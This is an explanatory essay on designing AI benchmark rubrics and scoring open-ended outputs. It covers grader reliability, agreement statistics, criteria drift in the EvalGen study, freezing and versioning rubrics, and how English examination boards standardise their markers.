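# Building Benchmark Tasks and Scoring AI Outputs While the Criteria Are Still Being Worked Out

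## What a benchmark score rests on

A benchmark is a set of tasks that evaluators give to AI models to score their outputs and compare the models. When a task has a single right answer, such as a multiplication problem, scoring takes no judgement. But models also write legal summaries, research code and medical advice, and evaluators often have to start grading such work before they have settled what a good output is. They write down requirements, read outputs, find that the requirements fall short and rewrite them. Each of these decisions affects the score they publish. Much of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from educational testing, where examiners faced the same difficulty with essays long before language models existed.

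### One task, from instructions to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can explain contracts to the people who signed them. Her benchmark is made up of tasks, each consisting of the instructions and materials a model receives and the output it must produce. One task supplies a twelve-page lease and asks for a letter of at most 200 words telling the tenant how to leave early and what leaving will cost. She then writes five criteria, each stating one requirement for the output. The person who judges the output against them is the grader. The criteria, their points and the rule that turns verdicts into a score make up the rubric. A grader applies the rubric to one model's letter as follows.

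| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that the tenant must give two months' notice | 3 | met |
| States that the tenant cannot give notice before month six | 3 | not met |
| States the £400 fee | 2 | met |
| Stays within 200 words | 1 | met |
| Uses language the tenant can follow | 1 | met |

The rule is to add the points, so the letter scores 7 out of 10. The letter also advises holding back the last month's rent and paying the fee out of it, which the evaluator did not expect and the lease forbids. None of the five criteria mentions rent, so the score stays at 7.

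Error can enter at every point on this path. In the instructions, for example, "what leaving will cost" might mean the £400 fee, or the fee plus the rent due during the notice period, and a model that gives only the combined sum may lose two points even though it read the lease more carefully. The materials can also introduce error if the lease is a standard form that circulates online with a commentary, because the model may have seen both in training. Evaluators call such exposure to tasks or answers contamination, and it means that a good letter may owe more to recall than to reading.

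The letter is also only one of many that the model might have written. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends several trials per task. It notes that outputs vary even when the evaluator sets the model's randomness to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

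The criteria leave out rent. Testing specialists call this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test omits an important part of what its designers meant to measure. The word limit may add something they didn't mean to measure. A letter of 204 words loses a point even if its account of the lease is sound. Unless brevity is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, the lost point is what the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) calls construct-irrelevant variance. The point values are also open to dispute, since nothing in the lease makes the month-six rule worth exactly three times as much as plain language.

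Next come the verdicts. Two graders may well differ over whether the tenant could follow the letter. An automated grader, meaning a program or AI model that judges outputs in place of a person, may be wrong in the same direction every time. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what a fallible grader does to a comparison between two models. Call the share of good outputs that the grader passes TPR and the share of bad outputs that it passes FPR. Then

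measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

If a grader passes 90% of correct outputs (TPR 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (FPR 0.2), two models whose true pass rates are 10 points apart will appear 7 points apart. This holds when the grader has the same error rates on both models. If it is more lenient with one model's style, the measured gap can also widen or reverse.

The scoring rule is the last step, and it can change the result even when the verdicts on each criterion stay the same. The letter gets 7 out of 10 if the scores are added up, but it fails under a rule that passes only letters meeting every criterion.

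In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) estimates how such losses combine in benchmarks where AI agents carry out tasks for simulated users. He multiplies the shares of valid signal that survive each step, so if 30% is lost when the evaluators generate tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judging, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it should carry no more weight than that, because it assumes the losses are independent and he could not put a figure on the judging step for any benchmark he examined. More concretely, he cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

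### Four ways to score an output

Instead of using a rubric, the evaluator could have asked how many months' notice the tenant must give and compared the reply with "2". For code, the equivalent is a suite of tests that the program either passes or fails. Scoring by exact answer or test takes little effort and gives the same result whoever runs it, although somebody still has to choose the answer or write the tests, and an exact-match check for "2" may reject "two months". The larger drawback is that it limits what she can ask. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to know.

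Scoring by rubric, as in the table above, matches what NCME defines as analytic scoring, in which graders judge each dimension separately and then combine the results. (Some rubrics describe a series of levels, each with its own requirements, instead of listing points.) This method helps anyone looking for a model's weak spots, because they can inspect the individual verdicts. The letter, for example, lost three points, all on the month-six rule. The rent advice illustrates the method's drawback.

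In what testing specialists call holistic scoring, a grader reads the whole letter and gives it one score based on overall impression. The grader can take the rent advice into account, and might give the letter 3 out of 10 because the advice would put the tenant in arrears. But the score alone doesn't show the reason for it. Another grader might also give the letter a 3 because it was dull.

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. A model's letter may be compared with another model's letter or with a reference solution, a human-made answer that the evaluators know or assume to be good. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Graders do not need to agree on the minimum standard for a pass, but the score is only relative. A bad letter wins if the other is worse, and a model's score falls when it is compared with stronger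 outputs, even if the model has not changed.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other graders, other tasks or another run. Validity is how far the score supports the conclusions drawn from it. According to NCME, validity concerns "a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use", so a benchmark has no validity in general. A high average on lease letters may support the conclusion that a model can find notice periods in leases but provide very little support for the conclusion that it can advise tenants.

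A benchmark can rank models consistently even when its verdicts on individual tasks are much less consistent. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents work together, reports that only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict under all three random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance element in a run). Comparing one half of the tasks with the other, however, gave a reliability of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because averaging over many tasks and seeds removes most of the noise. A reader who goes through single tasks looking for a model's weaknesses is therefore relying on the less reliable results.

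A score can be highly reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. A program that marked lease letters by counting their commas would return the same marks on every run, but those marks wouldn't measure the quality of the letters. Real cases are less obvious. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring in which a pupil had gone wrong. They asked the models to name the kind of failure, such as an arithmetic slip or a mistaken idea about the mathematics. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts by hand and settled their differences without seeing the models' labels. The models agreed with one another at 0.755 to 0.781 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but they agreed with the human labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. All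 three models tended to label failures as mistaken ideas where the researchers did not.

Someone who saw only the three models' labels would have taken the high agreement as a sign that the labels were right. The human labels are not fully reliable either. Before discussion, the two researchers had disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, with a kappa of 0.588, so the models matched the agreed labels about as well as the researchers had matched each other. Still, the study shows that graders can share a habit, and that measuring their agreement would not reveal it.

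The validity problem is more serious when the conclusion is about an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social-science term "construct" for a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as reasoning skill. Construct validity is how well a test captures the construct its designers had in mind. One check is whether scores on several benchmarks of the same ability correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the standard example of a mismatch, in which evaluators report a result about mathematical reasoning when they measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

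### A review of 445 benchmarks

People had relied largely on impressions of how common such mismatches are until Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, each in their own area, discarded 77 more, and filled in a detailed questionnaire on each remaining benchmark. The questionnaire covered what phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks and scoring method it used, and what claim it was meant to support.

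Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with terms like "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. In choosing tasks, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

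Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. AI models graded outputs in 17.1% of them and people did in 13.0%. The review therefore mostly covers benchmarks that leave little to a grader's judgement, and the failings it reports arise before anyone has to decide how to grade open-ended work.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, and their assessment is fairly favourable. GSM8K's designers defined what they were testing and wrote the problems from scratch. But solving them takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these failed. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. The reviewers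 accept GSM8K as a measure of school maths but are wary of treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, makes the same point about medicine, where passing a multiple-choice exam does not amount to a doctor's expertise because exams are a small part of what doctors do.

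The percentages deserve some caution. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed, on average, 68.1% of the time. On whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all, the yes-or-no question that the 78.2% figure above comes from, they agreed 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The search also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences. Still, other work supports the general picture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarking, and *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of that work, lists problems including biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination and failure to tell signal from noise.

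### Two graders and a hundred outputs

Interpreting the reviewers' 53.7% requires knowing what counts as good agreement. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail.

| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: pass** | 80 | 8 |
| **First grader: fail** | 7 | 5 |

The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict: 80 + 5 out of 100, or 85%.

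Cohen's kappa asks how much of that agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The first grader passes 88 outputs and the second passes 87. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass an output with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. They would thus agree 78% of the time without reading a word. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

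kappa = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

Macro F1 comes from the study of automatic classifiers. Each verdict gets an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared verdicts of that kind, divided by that doubled number plus all the disagreements. This gives 160 / (160 + 15) = 0.91 for "pass" and 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.40 for "fail". The fail score is much lower because there are only 5 shared fails, compared with 80 shared passes, and the same 15 disagreements count against both. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.66, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

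The three measures part company because most outputs pass. Two variations on the table make this visible.

| Verdicts on 100 outputs | Agreement rate | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass 80, both fail 5, split on 15 | 85% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Both pass 43, both fail 42, split on 15 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| First grader passes 88, second passes everything | 88% | 0 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the graders disagree just as often as in the first, but passes and fails are about equally common, so graders giving random verdicts would agree on only about 50 of the 100 outputs, against 78 in the first row. In the third row, a grader who passes every output agrees with a careful grader more often than a second careful grader does, so the agreement rate should not be trusted on its own.

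In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI graders agreed on a high percentage of verdicts in one category, but kappa was low because the data were so lopsided. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all categories.

Statisticians disagree about what to do with a low kappa like this. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats it as a paradox that kappa can fall when graders agree almost everywhere, just because one outcome is very common. For that reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI graders with deliberately lopsided test sets, replaces kappa with raw agreement and two alternatives. One of these, for pass-or-fail verdicts, is twice the agreement rate minus one. The benchmark reviewers used the same correction for their yes-or-no questions, and it turns their 53.7% into 0.07. For the first row above, it gives a respectable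 0.70. But it avoids the paradox by discarding the information that made kappa useful, so it also gives 0.76 to the grader who passes everything.

Collot and colleagues also object to macro F1, since it too shifts with the proportion of passes. For choosing an automated grader they recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of outputs deserving a pass that the grader passes and the share deserving a fail that it fails. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second scores higher on accuracy and macro F1. The first scores higher on balanced accuracy, and because its TPR − FPR is larger, it preserves more of the true gap between models. Their argument is a good one where the right verdicts are known, but evaluators who are still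 working out their criteria have only graders who differ, and must decide how many graders are enough.

A reader can calculate all of these figures from the four counts in the table, but none of the figures can replace the counts. Papers often don't report even one chance-corrected figure. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found no such figure in 26 of them.

### When to fix the criteria

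Better statistics would not reveal the fault in the rent advice. Even if two graders agreed on all five criteria, the letter would still score 7. If the evaluator had read thirty letters before settling the rubric, she might have noticed the fault and added a sixth criterion. If she adds it after publishing one model's results and grades the next model on all six, a 7 for the new model won't mean the same thing as a 7 for the old one. She can regrade the old letters, but that takes extra work, and her graders may no longer interpret the first five criteria as they once did. Grading changes people's criteria, an effect researchers call criteria drift.

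In its official guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always judge outputs comparably, using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It also says rubrics for open-ended tasks may need refining after evaluators see early outputs. To reconcile the two, it recommends that evaluators record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results; number each version of an evaluation; and adjust their procedure on one portion of the tasks while keeping another, unseen portion for the results they report.

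Cohn and colleagues worked in roughly this way. They set aside 330 excerpts for revising their definitions and went through about ten rounds, testing each revision on excerpts that had not prompted it, before labeling the final 100. This protects against definitions that fit only the cases already seen. But two trained people still did not always apply the definitions the same way, as the 29 disputed excerpts show, and a reserve of old outputs cannot contain a fault that first appears in a later model's outputs.

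Examination boards keep some questions unchanged across versions of a test so that they can compare the scores. Benchmark designers can do the same with anchor tasks, but only if they also keep the criteria for those tasks fixed, even those that turn out to be wrong. Evaluators who fix their criteria too early will miss faults that nobody foresaw, but changing the criteria too late leaves them with scores they can't compare.

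## How people's criteria change as they grade: the EvalGen study

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift while studying whether people who build products on language models could get automated graders that agreed with them, without having to grade hundreds of outputs by hand. Their tool, EvalGen, uses a person's grades on a few outputs to choose automated checks for the rest. The checks can be only as good as those grades, and many of the people who tried EvalGen changed their criteria as they graded.

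### From a prompt to a set of checks

EvalGen starts with a prompt that the user has already run on many inputs. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to suggest pass-or-fail criteria in plain language based on the prompt. The user can edit, delete or add criteria, and chooses whether code or a language model should check each one. For example, code can check a word limit, but a criterion such as "the tone is positive" needs a language model. The user can also write criteria unaided, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.

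GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is an automated grader, either a Python function or a prompt for a language model, that returns pass or fail. Several candidates are useful because a criterion such as "no hashtags" can be coded in more than one way, and some of GPT-4's code doesn't run.

While the candidate checks run, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look bad and outputs that look good, based on which checks they have failed so far. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so it counts against any candidate that fails that output. A thumbs-down is less informative because it doesn't identify the criterion that the output broke. If the user rejects an output because it contains an invented name, EvalGen wrongly credits a hashtag check that happens to fail the same output. Users could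 explain in writing what was wrong with a bad output, but four of the people who later tried the tool still asked to grade each criterion separately.

For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that best matches the user's grades. It measures the match with two figures. When it measures a set of checks together, it counts an output as failed if any check in the set fails it.

coverage = bad outputs that the checks fail / all bad outputs

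false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that the checks fail / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage, which is the share of bad outputs the checks catch, and the share of good outputs they pass. Alignment is 0 if the checks fail every output, despite perfect coverage, or if they pass every output, because they then catch no bad ones. Adding a check can raise both coverage and the false failure rate (the share of good outputs that fail) but never lower either, so the user can set a ceiling on the false failure rate.

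Before involving outside users, Shankar and colleagues compared the selection with that of SPADE, an earlier tool that writes and selects checks without asking anybody for criteria. They used 84 summaries of conversations between doctors and patients and 100 product descriptions, all written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| Outputs and tool | Checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
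|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48% |
| Medical summaries, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48% |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66% |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54% |

For EvalGen on the product descriptions, the formula gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66. EvalGen scores higher than SPADE and uses fewer than half as many checks, but it is still poor for comparing models. In Collot and colleagues' formula for a fallible grader, the true gap between two models' pass rates is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which equals coverage minus the false failure rate, here 0.34. Two models whose true pass rates are 10 points apart would therefore appear 3.4 points apart, and only 1 point apart under SPADE's checks. The test probably also overstates how well EvalGen works, since its criteria came from the same team that had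 decided which outputs were good.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

For the user study, the researchers posted on Twitter for people interested in "who validates the validators" and took the first nine who had experience building products on language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3.5 had to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the prompt, one of them switching the task to sentiment analysis, so the nine did not all grade the same outputs.

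Six participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. Only two, P4 and P9, began by grading, and each graded five to ten outputs. P9 chose this because it seemed to need the least thought, but later judged it the right way to start after finding rules that weren't in the prompt. P2, who had started from suggestions, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

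Participants then deleted some suggestions, added one or two criteria of their own and went on grading. Some stopped after ten outputs and others continued for ten minutes. Their criteria drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they met kinds of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. P2 and P8 at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. P7 noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags was supposed to forbid, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

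People who change their criteria don't always change their grades to match. P8 twice gave a thumbs-down to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so EvalGen was choosing checks to fit grades that P8 didn't agree with. Participants also disagreed with one another. P5 did not want Nike extracted from "#Nike", while P9 wanted the name without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and suited only P9.

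At the end, participants rated the statement that the checks aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They answered 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. In an April 2024 preprint, the researchers attributed low confidence mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, but they left that sentence out of the version published in October. The ratings give that explanation little support, and the low ones may just as well reflect poor checks. The five participants the researchers list under both kinds of drift averaged 4.0, and the other four averaged 3.5. If P7, who rethought the hashtag rule but is not on the list, counts as a sixth, the order reverses, to 3.5 against 4.3.

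Shankar and colleagues defend the small sample by saying that as few as five participants can reveal a good deal about a tool's usability. This is fair up to a point. If experienced people revise their criteria within 40 minutes on work this simple, then drift happens, and a tool that asks for criteria only at the start will miss some of them. But nine people are too few to establish how common drift is. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 21% to 86%, and these participants were not a random sample, because they had answered a post about validating validators. The evidence that people kept revising even when they had graded first is weaker still, because only two participants graded first and only one of them, P9, is on the list. The researchers also didn't measure whether the revised criteria were better than the old ones, or how much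 the revisions changed anyone's scores.

### From "all" to "most"

The proper-noun criterion shows how much this could affect scores. Suppose a model produces 20 outputs. Every entity is a proper noun in 8 outputs, most entities are (say, two out of three) in another 7, and the other 5 do worse.

| Criterion | Outputs that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All entities are proper nouns | 8 of 20 | 40% |
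| Most entities are proper nouns | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The model and its outputs are the same in both rows. If an evaluator publishes the 40% and then grades the next release under "most", a release that is no better will seem to have gained 35 points.

She may also change her mind halfway through. Say the first ten outputs include 4 with only proper nouns and 3 with mostly proper nouns, and the last ten include 4 of each. If she switches to "most" after the tenth output and doesn't regrade the first ten, she passes 4 and then 8, for a pass rate of 60%. Grading all twenty by the first criterion would give 40%, and by the second, 75%. The 60% also depends on the order of the outputs, and could have been different in another order.

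The change can reverse a ranking. A second model with 10 outputs of only proper nouns and 2 of mostly proper nouns scores 50% under "all" and 60% under "most". That is 10 points higher than the first model under "all" but 15 points lower under "most".

The right criterion depends on what the list of entities is for. If it feeds a search index that breaks on common nouns, "all" is right even if few outputs meet it. If someone will only skim the list, "most" may be what P2 and P8 had wanted from the start. The researchers say participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". This could mean that people discovered what they wanted or that they accepted what the LLM produced, and the study's findings can't be used to determine which.

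### How much can people write in advance?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because nobody can list every way an output might go wrong. But an evaluator planning her work needs to know how much of the final rubric she can write at the start.

The most direct evidence comes from *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024, final version 2026). They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for three prompts in their field, spending about ten minutes on each. Participants then saw outputs from three models and spent about 15 minutes refining or adding to their criteria. The criteria drifted, but the experts had already written many of those that drew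 on their training, such as minimum protein and limits on added sugar for a breakfast recommendation, working from the prompt alone. Some of the later changes may have come from the instructions, which invited everyone to revise. The study had no comparison group that revised its criteria without seeing outputs.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot. In the study, experts made their criteria more descriptive after comparing the chatbot's outputs with an automated grader's ratings. They seem to have been spelling out a standard more than replacing it.

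Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria kept adapting to whatever outputs came up. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep unsettling the standard. They argue by analogy here, since nobody in their study had longer than 40 minutes. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that criteria can settle. The researchers first watched 12 practitioners use a language model to score texts such as essays and CVs, and saw them discover criteria piecemeal, much as in the EvalGen study. They then built Attune, a tool that compares the texts in pairs and derives criteria from the differences. Eight experts worked with it for 35 to 40 minutes. Five of them added one or two criteria, five deleted between one and three, and after that the experts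 rarely went back to the list.

The list may have settled quickly because Attune had already processed the texts for the experts, so the result doesn't show that people can settle on criteria without looking at outputs. The experts also hadn't finished revising. Several wanted to change the definitions of criteria, which Attune didn't let them do directly, and they spent most of their remaining time on the rules that turn criteria into scores.

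People can change a grade without changing their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a person, appeared in both rounds without warning. The two sets of ratings for it had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. The weight participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. This looks more like inconsistency than drift, despite the paper's title. EvalGen's participants explained some of their changes aloud, so at least those were real changes of criteria. But no output was repeated, so there is no way to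 know how many of their other grades would have been different on another day.

### Fitting the criteria to one model

Some criteria are very hard to think of without outputs to compare. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a user who wants a column of totals added to a sales spreadsheet. One model writes formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. A rubric that checks only for correct totals gives both full marks, though the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits a figure. School examiners also settle their mark schemes using students' actual answers.

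When graders revise their criteria after seeing outputs, the criteria may come to describe whatever the model happens to do. Szymanski and colleagues asked groups of people and five language models for criteria. After seeing the outputs, all of them converged on features present in those outputs. The people also reacted to errors and gaps, but the language models did not, and the researchers warn that relying on language models alone could fit the criteria to flawed responses. People can miss gaps too. If no output asks about a patient's dietary history, for example, a grader may not think to require it.

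Hasanbeig and colleagues tested how much the criteria depend on which models' outputs are used to revise them. In their fully automated process for spreadsheet tasks, AI models drafted rubrics, graded outputs against them and rewrote criteria that missed errors or penalized valid work. Revising against one model's attempt changed 30 of 259 rubrics and left the grading about as accurate as before. Revising against outputs from three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, changed 29 rubrics, only 9 of which were among the 30. AI reviewers examined 19 of the rubrics that changed only in the three-model version, and judged 11 of the revisions to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions. They also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

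Several models are therefore better than one, but they don't protect against an error they all make. Some regressions occurred because the new rubrics accepted a mistake shared by all three models, two of which come from the same company. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the improvements is also limited, because they tested the new rubrics on the same outputs that had prompted the changes.

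An evaluator can guard against some of this by asking whether she could defend each change to someone who had never seen the outputs. Such a person could accept "The user will edit these figures later" as a reason, but not "Most of the outputs do it this way."

### Revise, freeze, regrade, then score fresh outputs

A more systematic remedy is to use some outputs to shape the criteria and others to produce the score, a split like the one Cohn and colleagues used. Suppose an evaluator has 300 tweets. Before anyone reads an output, she picks 100 tweets at random as a development set, on which the criteria may change. She runs several models on this set, hides which model wrote what, and lets her graders revise the criteria as often as they like, recording the output that prompted each change. She also decides in advance when to stop, for instance after 30 consecutive outputs prompt no revision.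 *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for people who use language models as graders, includes questions about whether they changed the criteria after tuning the grader and what their stopping rule was.

Then she freezes the criteria, including the wording, the weights, any examples and the scoring rule, and gives them a version number. Her graders regrade the whole development set without seeing their old verdicts. This gets rid of mixtures like the 60% above and tests the wording. If two graders still disagree about "#Nike", the criteria aren't ready, and she revises them again.

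Finally, every model answers the other 200 tweets, and the graders apply the frozen criteria to those outputs. Only these verdicts count towards the published scores. The scores are comparable because the same criteria applied to every model and nobody adjusted them to suit these outputs. But a criterion may still be wrong. A model that mixes proper and common nouns on the first 100 tweets will probably do so on the next 200, and if "most" was too lenient, the new outputs will pass just as easily. To catch that, she needs outputs from a model whose outputs weren't used to revise the criteria, or someone who knows what the list is for.

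Freezing the rubric matters even when nobody means to change the standard. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one AI model wrote three rubrics for each coding task from the same instructions. Their average lengths were almost the same, between 10.42 and 10.47 criteria. Yet scores for the same piece of code varied about four times as much across rubrics as across repeated judgements under one rubric (standard deviations of 0.0814 and 0.0200). The rubrics were separate drafts, not successive revisions, but the results suggest that rewording a rubric can change scores far more than regrading the same work does.

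Graders can become more lenient even when the criteria are frozen, so it helps to include some old outputs among the new ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with their repeated idea. They had tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea gained 0.44 points without having changed. Correcting for that left a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the higher scores weren't clear evidence of better ideas.

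P9 asked whether maintaining an evaluation over time would mean running the entire process again, and for the most part it does. When the fresh outputs reveal a fault that no criterion covers, the evaluator can report it alongside the scores and add a criterion to the next version. She then has to regrade the saved outputs of earlier models before comparing them with new ones. The 200 tweets have also become development material, so she needs new ones for the next set of scores.

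## How examination boards settle a mark scheme and calibrate markers

School examination boards revise their criteria after reading real answers, freeze them, and then hold thousands of markers to the frozen version. They have long worked this way, and their records show how closely graders can follow a shared standard and how much they still differ. In England, four boards offer the GCSE, which most pupils sit at 16, and the A level, which they sit at 18. One of them, OCR, has over 14,000 examiners. Most examiners are current or former teachers, with an average of 10 years' marking experience, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from the government regulator, Ofqual. The boards call a rubric a mark scheme, and a candidate's answers to one paper a script.

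### Settling the mark scheme

A few days after the exam, the senior examiners for a paper meet to try a draft mark scheme on completed scripts. Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), which draws on visits to seven boards in 2013, gives the fullest account of what happens next. The principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper, goes through students' answers with the assistant principal examiners and team leaders, and they amend the scheme where the answers show a need. They also agree marks for a stock of answers across the full range of performance. Some of these are used for practice, some as a qualifying test and some as hidden checks during marking. Choosing so many answers takes two or three days when examiners mark on screen, compared with one day when they mark on paper.

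Ordinary markers may also have a say in the mark scheme. *Check, check and check again*, an article in the education magazine Tes, describes a Scottish exam whose examining team modified the scheme after sampling scripts and then put the proposed changes to the markers. The team discussed the markers' comments and agreed a final version before marking began.

The sample scripts come from the same candidates the scheme will grade. In a benchmark of three models, sampling this way would risk fitting the criteria to one of them, but with thousands of candidates, a few dozen scripts can hardly make the scheme favour any one person.

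### Practice and qualification

Examination boards call calibration "standardisation". Before a standardisation meeting, markers try the scheme on some scripts by themselves. At the meeting, the principal examiner talks them through examples. They then split into teams, mark a practice script and compare their marks for each question before starting the next script. The team leader writes down everyone's marks, which should get closer together with each script.

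Many boards now standardise markers online. In 2013, OCR did this for 83% of its exam units, while the Welsh board WJEC still held meetings for 97%. Online, markers work through practice answers on their own. *Online standardisation*, a report for Ofqual, explains that markers can see the agreed mark for each answer, the reasons for it and notes showing where the candidate earned the marks.

On-screen markers then take a qualifying test in which they mark scripts, usually five to ten, that the senior team has already marked. A marker who fails can try a second set, and the board stops anyone who fails again from marking. Markers who work on paper usually send their team leader at least ten scripts from their own pile instead.

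### Seeds, tolerances and stops

Markers are still checked after they pass the test. The marking software mixes pre-marked answers, called seeds, at random among the live ones, and markers can't tell which are which. About one answer in 20 is a seed, so a marker who starts making mistakes will mark about 20 answers, on average, before reaching the next seed. Cambridge's international board puts more seeds at the start of each marker's work, when mistakes in applying the scheme are easiest to correct.

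Boards let a marker differ from the agreed mark by a set tolerance, to allow for legitimate differences in judgement. In 2013 many boards used a tolerance of up to 6% of the available marks, which is nearly 5 marks on an 80-mark paper. In mathematics the tolerance may be zero.

According to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), when a marker's marks on a question fall outside the tolerance, the board temporarily stops them from marking that question, but not others. The team leader reviews their work and gives feedback. After repeated stops, the board may permanently give the question to someone else, and Tes reports that it then re-marks what the original marker had already done. For longer answers, some boards also have two people mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. If the marks are too far apart, a senior examiner decides.

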